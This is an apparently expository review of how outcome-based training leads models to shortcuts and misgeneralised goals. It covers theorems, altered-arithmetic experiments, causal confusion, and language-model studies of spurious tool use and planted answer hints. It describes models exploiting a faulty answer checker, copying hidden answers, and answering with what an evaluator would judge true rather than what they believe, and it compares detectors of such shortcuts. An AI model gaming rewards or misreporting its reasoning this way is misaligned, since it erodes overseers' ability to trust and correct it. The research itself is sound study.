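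Suppose that "choose the longer answer" takes 100 bits to describe and multiplication takes 1,000. In the set where the longer answer is correct 98% of the time, the length rule leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty per question and flawless multiplication leaves none. With 1,000 questions, the totals are 241 bits for length and 1,000 for multiplication. Multiplication has the lower total once there are more than about 6,400 questions, and with 10,000 the totals are 1,514 and 1,000. If the longer answer is always correct, neither rule leaves any uncertainty, so the length rule has the lower total however many questions there are.

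Marty and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, where networks had to tell whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also predicted the answer, but less reliably than its shape. Networks relied on colour when they had few training pictures and on shape when they had more. Across versions of the task, the predicted and actual points at which networks switched from colour to shape had a correlation of 0.976, although the real networks switched gradually.

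Every picture also carried a watermark. In another version of the task, the watermark predicted the answer better than shape did but took much longer to learn, because the network had to memorise many patterns. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on shape, but those trained on more data switched to the watermarks. Here the shortcut was harder to learn than the causal feature, contrary to Chen and colleagues' second premise, and more data made the networks less robust.

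These results qualify Chen and colleagues' Theorem 2, which concerns the claim that more data will fix shortcuts. Let η, the "semantic coverage", be the share of the new situations in which the shortcut still gives the right answer, and let δ be the smallest average loss in the rest. The expected loss in the new situations is then at least

(1 − η) δ.

If new question writers ignore length, η is 0.5. With a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, a model that relies on length has an expected loss of at least 0.5. The number of training questions does not appear in the formula, so a million more questions with the same pattern would not lower the bound. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* reaches a similar conclusion about purely observational data and argues that only interventions can resolve the problem.

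The theorem assumes that the model's prediction depends only on S, but more data might change that. A model that relies on length for a tenth of questions and calculates correctly on the rest has an expected loss of 0.05, far below the bound of 0.5. If the shortcut is perfect in training, more data of the same kind creates no pressure to stop using it, so the theorem's assumption is at least stable. If the shortcut fails in 2% of cases, more data includes more failures, and the compression account predicts that the model will eventually stop relying on it.

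Chen and colleagues formally define coverage by grouping questions that require the same reasoning and asking in which groups the shortcut is valid. This would miss the variation that matters here, which occurs within a group. For example, 17 × 24 requires the same multiplication whether the correct answer is the longer or the shorter one, so both versions belong to the same group, but the shortcut works for only one of them.

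### What counts as easy for a pretrained model

Chen and colleagues define difficulty for a network with random initial parameters, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model starts after the model has been trained on a vast amount of text. The model may already be able to use both the shortcut and the causal feature. If so, the important factor is how likely it is to use each one when reinforcement learning begins.

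Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains this for rewards of 0 or 1. Every mixture of correct responses earns the maximum, so there are infinitely many optimal policies and the reward does not distinguish between them. A penalty for drifting from the starting model breaks the tie. As the penalty becomes very small, the best policy approaches the starting model with its incorrect responses removed:

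p*(y) = a(y) / A for each correct response y,

where a(y) is the starting model's probability of giving y, and A is its total probability of being correct. Suppose the starting model gets the right answer by going by length 30% of the time and by calculating 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. The ideal result of training is then 75% length and 25% calculation. Calculation survives, and the ratio of three to one is unchanged.

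Real training may not reach this ideal. Dymetman argues that a network that cannot represent p* exactly tends to concentrate on a few correct responses as the penalty shrinks. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, prove a similar result for a toy model of reasoning without such a penalty, in which training drives the probability of rare but valid lines of reasoning towards zero. Their example is the question of whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11, which can be answered correctly either by comparing the numbers from left to right or by calculating. Only calculation works for comparing 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0, but training may already have removed it.

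Bu and colleagues call this a simplicity bias, although an "easy" line of reasoning in their model is just one that the pretrained model is already likely to produce. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that, among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs favours those closest to the original model. If pretraining has made careful working more likely than guessing from surface features, the same tendency would help preserve it.

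Outcome rewards can produce systematic reasoning. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a puzzle in which the model sees the links of two separate chains and a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. The model can follow the links forward, or it can wander back and forth along the chain until it reaches the end, which earns almost the same reward. They prove that a simple transformer learns to follow the links if it starts with a slight preference for moving forward and enough of the training puzzles start near the end. Without those easy puzzles, it learns essentially nothing for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

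They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to solve systems of equations, rewarding only the final answer and its format. Training on only the hardest problems gave 52.9% accuracy on problems of that difficulty, while training on a mixture of easy and hard problems gave 96.2%. In a version where each variable depended on one other, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the variables back and then calculated forward.

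The puzzle has no one-step shortcut that earns full reward, so it does not meet the first premise of Chen and colleagues' theorem, and this result does not contradict the theorem. The result still counts against the broader claim that rewarding only answers teaches models to avoid reasoning.

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) also provides direct evidence of a shortcut forming during RLVR. A model learned to answer questions about videos confidently without using the video. Adding a penalty for this reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut. With a weaker penalty, the shortcut formed quickly and then receded slowly as training continued. The strongest penalty reduced the shortcut-reliance score by 0.43 and accuracy by 0.27, so the shortcut had apparently accounted for some of the model's accuracy.

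### Arithmetic with altered rules

Chen and colleagues tested their theory by changing the rules of arithmetic. They took 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them under new rules stated in the prompt. For example, addition might come before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. They discarded the unsolvable problems, which left 472. An answer counted as correct only if it followed the new rules.

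The table compares three models under outcome supervision and under process supervision, which also scores the intermediate steps. It shows averages over five runs and the altered-rule accuracy as a share of the usual accuracy.

| Model | Supervision | Usual rules | Altered rules | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9% | 58.7% | 84% |
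| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1% | 73.4% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8% | 36.8% | 77% |

The two kinds of supervision gave almost the same accuracy under the usual rules, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. With outcome supervision, models often restated the new rule correctly but then went back to the usual order of operations. In their third theorem, Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of process supervision to step rewards that reduce the reward for taking the shortcut.

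Under outcome supervision, accuracy fell by 29.9 percentage points in the 3B model and 35.6 in the 7B model when the usual rules were altered. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at memorising shortcuts. But the 7B model also did better under the altered rules and kept almost the same share of its accuracy, so most of the wider gap reflects its higher accuracy under the usual rules.

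A more serious problem is that the experiment does not recreate the theorem's situation. The shortcut here is the usual order of operations, which the models learned in pretraining and which is correct in ordinary mathematics. Chen and colleagues did not plant a misleading feature in the reward data and test whether outcome training selected it. They also report no results for the models before either kind of training, so outcome supervision may have created the reliance on the usual rules, strengthened it or left it unchanged.

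The paper names its software and hardware but gives few details of the training, and it does not describe the training problems or how the process reward judged a step. If the process reward checked whether steps followed the rules in the prompt, it may have taught the models to follow stated rules. That would be a useful result, but it would not show that outcome rewards had erased a causal feature.

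Chen and colleagues also looked for the causal feature inside Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They wrote problems in which a symbol did not have its usual meaning, such as a plus sign that stood for multiplication. They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the symbol and the operation it stood for from the network's internal values at each layer. After outcome supervision, the probes identified the symbol almost perfectly from the first layer, but their accuracy for the operation was about chance in every layer. After process supervision, accuracy for the operation rose considerably in layers 16 to 24.

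This is the most direct evidence that the causal feature disappears, but it comes from one run per model. A linear probe can also miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. And a model that writes out the new rule before breaking it must have represented the rule somehow, so at least some of its errors look like failures to use information rather than to encode it.

### Ties between optimal policies

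In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that shortcuts are easier to learn. Xu analyses how the optimal policy changes with the reward. The value of the best action varies smoothly with the reward, but the choice of action may not. If two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one strictly better, so the optimal policy can jump from one to the other. Rewards of 0 and 1 for final answers create many such ties, because every route to the correct answer earns the same reward.

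The framework treats spurious reasoning, in which a model guesses the answer and then writes a plausible justification, as the result of an incomplete reward:

R_true = R_train + R_missing.

Here R_train scores the answer and R_missing would score the reasoning. Suppose that, in a situation the trained policy reaches, another action is just as good under R_train and better under R_missing. Xu proves that the policy then earns strictly less of the true reward than it could, even though it is optimal in training.

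Like the lemma by Friedl and colleagues, this shows that outcome rewards permit bad reasoning, but not that they select it. Xu describes such a model as rationally taking the path of least resistance, but if both paths earn the same reward, a rational agent has no reason to prefer either, so something outside the reward has to break the tie. Chen and colleagues attribute the choice to ease of learning. Xu points out that a penalty for drifting from the starting model also favours whatever that model already tends to do when rewards are equal.

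Designers can add a small reward term to break ties, but it may favour the wrong policy. Xu recommends length penalties to make reasoning efficient. In the arithmetic example, suppose calculating takes 200 more tokens than going by length, and the penalty is 0.0003 per token. Calculating then receives 0.06 less reward, so the shortcut becomes the only optimal policy.

Xu also trained several versions of a 72-billion-parameter model with three reward models, for safety, human values and general requests. A change to the safety reward that Xu describes as slight led to large changes in performance on tests of safety and values. So did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. This fits the theory, but random variation between training runs could produce similar changes. Xu acknowledges that the theory describes optimal policies and leaves out the noisy training process that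 approaches them.

One remedy for sudden jumps is entropy regularisation, which rewards randomness in the policy. Xu proves that the policy then changes smoothly with the reward. But smoothness weakens small corrections. Suppose calculation and the shortcut earn equal reward, and a designer adds a bonus of 0.001 for calculation. Without regularisation, the optimal policy always calculates. With a regularisation strength of 0.1 and a single choice between the two, it calculates only 50.25% of the time.

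## What correct reasoning requires beyond high reward

A designer can give a bonus for calculating only if there is some way to tell that the learner calculated. Neither a right answer nor a page of correct working is enough to show this. In a person who is good at arithmetic, four properties usually go together: the answer is right, the stated argument is valid, that argument produced the answer, and the person would still follow the arithmetic if the question looked different. A trained policy can have some of these properties without the others.

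### Four properties of a good answer

Suppose a learner writes that 17 × 20 is 350 and 17 × 4 is 58, so 17 × 24 is 408. The first product is ten too high and the second is ten too low, so the errors cancel. An outcome reward is 1 because the final answer is right, even though the argument is invalid.

Another learner chooses 408 because it is the longer answer, then adds the correct working, 340 + 68. The argument is now valid, but the learner did not use it to reach the answer. If the longer answer had been 398, this learner would have chosen 398. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* describes the same fault in language models that answer questions about cause and effect. A model that relies on a correlation can give the same answer as one that works out the effect of an intervention, and both receive the same reward.

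A third learner multiplies and uses the result whenever a question is in digits, but goes by length when the numbers are in words. It reaches the right answer to "17 × 24" by a valid argument. Rewriting the question as "seventeen times twenty-four" changes how the learner answers, even though the arithmetic is the same. Unlike the first three properties, which a single answer can have, the fourth can be shown only by a policy's behaviour across many situations.

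Having one of these properties also does not guarantee having another. A network might multiply reliably inside its layers but write no working, or write nonsense. Its choices would follow the arithmetic under every change of wording, even though it stated no valid argument. A learner could also write "the longer answer is usually right, so I choose it", which accurately describes how it chose but is a poor argument that the answer is the correct product.

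The condition from Tong and colleagues, P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), captures only half of the fourth property. A robot that moves at random satisfies it, because it ignores the object as well as the background. The policy must also respond correctly when the causal feature changes.

### The brake light

The best-known example of a policy that lacks the fourth property comes from imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. The score measures how well the policy predicts those actions, but a high score can mislead in the same way as a high reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One network sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the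 same picture with the dashboard masked.

Both networks, one with the dashboard masked and one that can see its brake light, predict the driver's actions well. On the road, only the network with the masked dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, which works in the recordings because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. But once that network is in control, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it never starts braking.

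Causal confusion occurs when a policy trained to imitate an expert treats something that merely accompanies the expert's actions as their cause. A typical symptom is that the policy performs worse when given more information. De Haan and colleagues produced this effect in the video game Pong by displaying the previous action as a number on the screen. The policy then predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations more accurately but played worse.

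They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, in which the network that predicted the expert better drove worse. The experiment compared networks with and without a record of the car's recent path. On held-back recordings, the network with the record had a lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error), at 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

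Switching the brake light on by hand and watching the human driver would expose the mistake, because the driver would not react. But it is hard to know which feature to switch. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or more than a million for 20 features. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained a single network that could act on any subset of the features. To find the right subset, they used evidence that the recordings did not contain, either by asking the expert about situations where the candidate policies disagreed or by running the candidates and comparing their rewards.

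*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this problem a continuing hazard and lists later cases, such as driving policies that see their own speed and learn that a stopped car stays stopped. It also notes a dissenting view that the failures come from a shift in the situations the policy meets once its own actions affect what it sees. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports the same confusion in reward functions learned from people's preferences in three robot tasks, even with many comparisons.

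### Watching and acting

A network that learned to drive by reinforcement learning could escape the brake-light trap. If it ever braked with the light off, it would find that the car slowed down and the light came on. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* gives the condition under which acting provides this kind of evidence. If the agent's own control signal sets a variable X, independently of whatever normally determines X, then

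P(Y | agent sets X to x) = P(Y | do(X = x)),

so what the agent observes afterwards is the true effect of X on Y. Random exploration meets this condition. A settled policy may not, as with the agents of Suau and colleagues, whose arrival at the green end depended on the signal they had seen.

However, an agent can only experiment on things its actions affect, so it cannot separate features that the environment always pairs. The CoinRun agent could learn what jumping does, but it could not move the coin to another part of the level. The arithmetic learner could choose either answer but could not make one shorter.

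Suppose hospital records show that half the patients took a drug, and that 90% of them recovered, compared with 30% of the others. The drug may work, or it may do nothing and doctors may have given it to patients with a mild form of the disease, who would have recovered more often anyway. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* proves that a reward depending only on who took the drug and who recovered cannot rule out that the drug works. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that can choose who takes the drug, and records what follows, can eventually rule it out.

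Whether an agent acts or only watches seems to matter more here than its reliance on outcome rewards, which the paper presents as the limitation. An agent that assigned the drug at random and earned reward for each recovery would also learn the drug's effect from outcome rewards alone.

An agent can still learn how to experiment by watching. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained an agent purely by imitation. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links. An expert set each variable in turn, watched what changed, and then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable most. In training, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated.

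In some tests, changing D was the best way to raise E. The agent found this link by experimenting and earned close to the optimal reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever intervention had given the highest value. A follow-up showed that the agent had to intervene during the test, not just observe the variables.

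Unlike the CoinRun agent, this agent could set every variable. Lampinen and colleagues also found that explanations in ordinary language allowed agents to generalise correctly from training data in which features were perfectly confounded. In the arithmetic example, a note that an answer is right "because it is the product" would similarly distinguish the product from the answer's length, even if the longer answer were always correct.

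### What robust behaviour implies

A system trained on the hospital records to predict recovery would learn to predict recovery for patients who took the drug and no recovery for the others. It would be right 80% of the time, the best possible score from this information, whether or not the drug works. If the hospital then stops giving the drug to anyone, the system will predict that no patient recovers. If the drug works, 30% of patients recover without it and the system is right 70% of the time. If the drug does nothing, 60% recover and the system is right only 40% of the time. Optimal performance on one distribution therefore does not show that the system has the right causal model.

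Optimal performance on enough different distributions shows correct reasoning. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider shifts made up of local interventions, which change a variable in a way that does not depend on the other variables, for example by fixing its value. They also consider mixtures, which apply different interventions with chosen probabilities. They prove that if an agent acts optimally under all such mixtures, its policies contain enough information to reconstruct the causal links and probabilities of everything that influences its utility.

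The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its prediction. If the drug works, most patients in a ward where nobody gets it do not recover, so the agent predicts no recovery. Suppose an experimenter then leaves a share q of these patients alone and makes the rest recover by some other means. The agent knows q and must make the same prediction for every patient. If an untreated patient fails to recover with probability p, predicting no recovery is right with probability pq, and predicting recovery is right with probability 1 − pq. The best prediction switches when pq = 1/2, so someone who sees the agent switch at q can calculate p = 1/(2q).

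The table gives the switching point for this case and three others. In those three, most patients recover if left alone, so the agent starts by predicting recovery, and the experimenter must instead prevent recovery in the patients who are not left alone. The agent again switches at q = 1/(2p), where p is now the probability that a patient left alone recovers. The probabilities for a working drug come from an abstract example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025).

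| Ward | If the drug works | If the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the drug | q = 5/7, so 30% recover | q = 5/6, so 60% recover |
| Everyone gets the drug | q = 5/9, so 90% recover | q = 5/6, so 60% recover |

To predict optimally in all these wards, the agent must switch its prediction in the right places, and the switching points show whether the drug affects recovery. The full proof repeats the procedure for the causes of those causes. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes this as working upstream from the agent's utility.

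The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent knows which shift has occurred and does well under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable.
- The best decision depends on the situation. If one decision were always best, the agent would not need to know anything.
- The agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect its utility. Predicting recovery qualifies, but walking through a maze does not.
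- The environment is not one of a vanishingly small set of finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

If the agent is imperfect but its regret δ is small, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to δ, although the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for low regret.

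No ordinary test comes close to covering every mixture, so the theorem cannot be used to certify an agent that passed a few hundred unusual cases. It is more useful as a warning that if the training data are not enough to determine whether a drug works, no training method can guarantee good behaviour under all the shifts where the answer matters. A learner might still guess correctly because of its inductive biases.

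Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions change their environment. An example from their earlier paper is a sprinkler controller that is rewarded for wet grass and penalised for using water.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals and keep the environment the same. Their agent can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, and its probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. An observer can then recover an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy with an error of at most

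√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.75 when n = 2, which is useless, and about 0.11 when n = 51. The proof relies on which alternative the agent pursues when given an either-or goal. For example, the goal might be for a move to succeed either more than k times in n attempts or at most k times. The value of k at which the agent's choice changes shows roughly how often the move succeeds.

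By contrast, an agent that only has to bring about the right next state need not have such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from its policy. They also point out that learning to pursue new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. For instance, an agent that can predict how a room's temperature and thermometer reading change together could reach any combination that normally occurs without knowing which causes the other. It would need that causal knowledge to predict what would happen if someone held a match to the thermometer.

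The theorem covers fully observed environments, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the idea to partial observation. Richens and colleagues stress that their proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Right model, wrong goal

All these theorems assume good performance on some goal, which could be a proxy. A mouse that can reach the corner of any maze, however the walls are rearranged, must have learned how walls affect routes, but not necessarily anything about cheese, which doesn't affect whether it reaches the corner. Similarly, the CoinRun agent may not have needed to learn anything about coins.

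Other agents may fully understand the intended goal. Suppose a medical system trains on cases in which the patients who recovered were exactly those whose blood tests returned to normal. Its designers want patients to recover, but aiming for normal test results would have earned the same reward. A hospital then uses the system, and one of the drugs available there corrects the test result without curing the patient.

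| | Intended goal: recovery | Proxy goal: a normal blood test |
|---|---|---|
| **Right causal model** | Prescribes the drug that cures the disease | Knows which drug cures, but prescribes the one that corrects the test more reliably |
| **Wrong causal model** | Prescribes a useless drug because the mild cases in its records had taken it | Prescribes a drug that it wrongly expects to correct the test |

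The system that knows which drug cures the disease but aims for a normal test result has misgeneralised its goal without making a mistake about cause and effect. Friedl and colleagues give a general version of this case, in which an agent can be optimal for its original training objective under every shift and still answer questions with whatever its evaluator would judge true instead of what it believes.

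The system that prescribes the useless drug in order to cure people has the opposite fault, because its goal is right but its reasoning is wrong. Reasoning can also fail without any goal being involved. The network that brakes when the light is on may just turn pictures into pedal movements, and a multiplication error is not an attempt to achieve anything.

A randomised trial of the useless drug would correct the system whose goal is patient recovery, but a trial showing which drug cures would not change the prescriptions of the system whose goal is normal test results, because it already has that information.

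Prescriptions alone may not show which fault a system has. A system that keeps choosing the useless drug might believe the drug works, or it might know the drug is useless but have learned to prescribe it as a goal. Richens and colleagues describe goal, world model and policy as three quantities, any two of which help to determine the third. Someone who observes only the prescriptions sees only the policy. The researchers note that one can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts completely at random. Giving the system the trial results and checking whether its prescriptions change would be more informative than watching it for longer.

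### Where prediction from behaviour stops

Checking whether new evidence changes the prescriptions is a counterfactual test. If the behaviour changes, the altered feature affects it, at least in that situation. If the behaviour stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the feature has no effect, because the policy may be able to produce the same response from another feature.

Suppose a learner picks the longer answer and, if the lengths are equal, picks the one containing the word "product". Given "408, which is the product of the two numbers" and "398", it picks the first. If the wrong answer is padded to equal length, the learner still picks the correct one because it contains "product". If that word is removed but the correct answer is kept longer, the learner picks it for its length. Someone who ran only these two tests might conclude that the learner was calculating. Changing both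 features at once would reveal that it relies on them, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of features.

An observer who cannot test an agent in a new situation must extrapolate from its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) analyses how far such extrapolation can go. Its assumptions are generous: the observer knows the results of every decision in the training environment, the agent's beliefs about those results are correct, and the agent always makes the best decision according to its own causal model.

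In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and a patient's blood pressure also influences the outcome. The system then moves to patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one particular level. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree on everything observable in training. Their equations imply these probabilities of a good outcome:

| Patients and causal model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
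|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fixed blood pressure, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Fixed blood pressure, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Past behaviour fits both models, so an observer cannot tell which treatment the system will choose. In training, 40% of patients had the relevant blood pressure naturally. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at that blood pressure, and each treatment might work for anywhere from none to all of them. Treatment 1's success rate could therefore be between 0.4 and 1.0, and treatment 0's between 0.2 and 0.8. The advantage the system expects from treatment 1 could be between −0.4 and 0.8.

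The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if treatment 1's lead among the cases seen is larger than the share of cases not seen. Here the lead is 0.2 and the unseen share is 0.6, so the observer cannot rule it out. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition and show that no better rule exists without further assumptions. Evidence from several training environments narrows the range. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any choice.

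A proxy goal makes prediction even harder. Suppose the system pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the designers' measure with at least 90% probability when that measure indicates health. The range for treatment 1's advantage then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the system's notion and the designers' measure are related, the range covers every possible value, from −1 to 1.

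These limits apply to an observer who must allow for every causal model that fits the record. Brown and Young predicted their maze agents' choices much more successfully, but they had trained hundreds of similar agents and could assume that the next would resemble the others. Bellot and colleagues obtain narrower ranges when the observer already knows part of the causal structure. An observer cannot get either kind of knowledge from one agent's record of success.

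## Language models trained on correct answers

Chen and colleagues' experiment with altered arithmetic tested a habit that the models already had before reinforcement learning, so it could not show whether training on correct answers creates new shortcuts. Experimenters can test this directly by planting a shortcut in the training questions, which for a language model can be just a few irrelevant words. Because language models write out their reasoning before they answer, researchers can also check whether the answer depends on that reasoning.

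### A cue that triggers searches

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer questions using a web search and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual, where searching helps, and half were maths problems, where running Python can help. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

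In each experiment, the researchers added one cue to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. The cues included a label that looked like a reference to a web index, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between tags. None of these cues affects whether a question needs a search, but in training they appeared on exactly the questions where searching helped.

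The researchers then ran a counterfactual test, giving the trained model the same maths problems with and without the cue. The training problems came from a collection called DeepMath, while GSM8K is a set of school word problems not used in training.

| Cue | Test set | Searches with / without cue | Accuracy with / without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6% / 2.7% | 53.4% / 54.0% |
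| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1% / 0.9% | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| "Reference" | DeepMath | 9.5% / 1.8% | 56.4% / 57.8% |
| "Reference" | GSM8K | 21.3% / 1.2% | 86.4% / 89.2% |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 23.4% / 1.7% | 48.8% / 57.4% |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | 9.5% / 0.0% | 81.6% / 93.4% |

Every cue led to needless searches, and the largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. Before training, the model almost never searched on these problems, with or without a cue.

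Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points where the effect was largest, so checking only the final answers would have missed it. The model can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. Accuracy fell more with the answer-tag cue, by 8.6 points on DeepMath and 11.8 on GSM8K. The shortcut probably explains only part of the fall on DeepMath, since a model trained without any cue also did 5.2 points worse when the prompt included the instruction about tags. That model lost no accuracy on GSM8K. However, searches on GSM8K rose by only 9.5 points with the cue, less than the fall in accuracy, so the cue may also have reduced accuracy in other ways.

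Yang and colleagues say that a policy has a spurious association between a cue and a tool T if two conditions hold for a question x:

π(T | x, cue) ≫ π(T | x)

P(R = 1 | x, T) ≤ P(R = 1 | x, not T)

The cue must make the model much more likely to use the tool, and the tool must give no advantage on that question. Under this definition, the shortcut need not reduce reward, so it can survive training on final answers.

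### When the cue takes hold

The reverse experiment produced no clear shortcut. Yang and colleagues added programming cues, such as the opening line of a Python script, to the maths problems and then checked whether these cues led to needless Python calls on factual questions. The calls rose by at most 5.2 points, and the cues had about as much effect on a model that had never seen them in training.

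The difference may be because the model had learned to earn reward by searching but not by running Python. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model associates a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well. This makes sense for outcome rewards, because an update that makes searching more likely on a cued question can strengthen the model's response to the cue as well as to the question.

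Programming cues might also be weaker, so the researchers swapped the cues between the two tasks. Needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points when factual questions carried programming cues, and needless Python calls rose by at most 2.2 points when maths problems carried search cues. A strong shortcut therefore needed both a tool the model had learned to use and a cue whose meaning suited that tool. The model had probably seen labels similar to the web-index label near search results in pretraining, even though the label is irrelevant to whether a problem needs a search.

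The evidence about competence is weak. It comes from comparing two kinds of question that differ in many other ways, with only one training run per cue. Each run had only 30 updates, or about two passes through the questions.

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer-tag cue accompanied factual questions:

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Increase in searches on DeepMath | Increase on GSM8K |
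|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut appeared at 80% and above and mostly disappeared at 70% and below. Yang and colleagues do not establish whether the threshold would be the same for other cues or with longer training.

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. The language model's shortcut persisted even when a fifth of the cued questions were maths problems. This is probably because an agent that runs past the coin loses the reward, while a model that searches needlessly still gets the full reward if its answer is right. The reward on a cued maths problem therefore hardly distinguishes a model that uses the shortcut from one that searches only when it needs to.

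Yang and colleagues penalised unnecessary tool calls during training. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each call was necessary, meaning that a competent model could not answer the question correctly without the tool. Each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5, so a correct answer received 0.5 instead of 1 after one needless search, and 0 after two. After this training, the cues raised searches by at most 0.3 points. With the answer-tag cue present, accuracy on GSM8K was 91.8%, compared with 81.6% after training without the penalty.

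The reported results for the penalty come from maths problems, which need no searches, so they do not show whether the model still searched when a factual question required it. The penalty also relies on the judge to identify which calls are necessary, and any mistakes it makes would become part of the reward.

### Confidence that comes too early

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, planted shortcuts to the answer. In one experiment, the index number of each maths question was also its correct answer, so copying that number was enough to earn the reward. In another, the program that checked answers accepted any number divisible by 5 as well as the correct one. In a third, which involved no training, the researchers included the correct answer in the prompt and attributed it to a Stanford professor. They also built similar cases with questions about computer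 code.

The faulty checker is a case of specification gaming because the reward was wrong. The index numbers are closer to goal misgeneralisation because every reward was accurate, but the training questions still allowed a shortcut. Models that learned to use these hints earned more reward than models trained on clean questions, but failed when the hints were missing or misleading.

Zhang and colleagues classified an answer as a shortcut if it was right with the hint and wrong without it. For the faulty checker, they counted answers that passed it but failed an accurate one. Both methods require knowing what the shortcut is, so they looked for a sign of shortcut use that would also work when the shortcut is unknown.

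Their method stops the model after each step of its reasoning and forces it to answer. If p_i is the probability of token i as the first token of that answer, the model's confidence is

C = Σ p_i log p_i.

Confidence here is the negative of the entropy of the token probabilities. It is 0 if one token has all the probability and becomes more negative as the probability spreads out. With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely tokens give −1 and eight give −3. A model that works out its answer should become confident gradually, whereas one that has copied it can be confident from the start. The area under the curve of confidence against progress through the reasoning summarises this difference.

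The table compares this method with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that checked the written reasoning for signs of cheating. It shows F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

| Source of the shortcut | Maths: reading / confidence | Code: reading / confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint | 0.64 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
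| Answer hidden in the question | 0.62 / 0.90 | 0.38 / 0.75 |
| Faulty checker | 0.60 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.80 |

Confidence was much more informative than the text when training had created the shortcut, but it helped little or not at all with the professor's hint. The model's stated confidence was unreliable.

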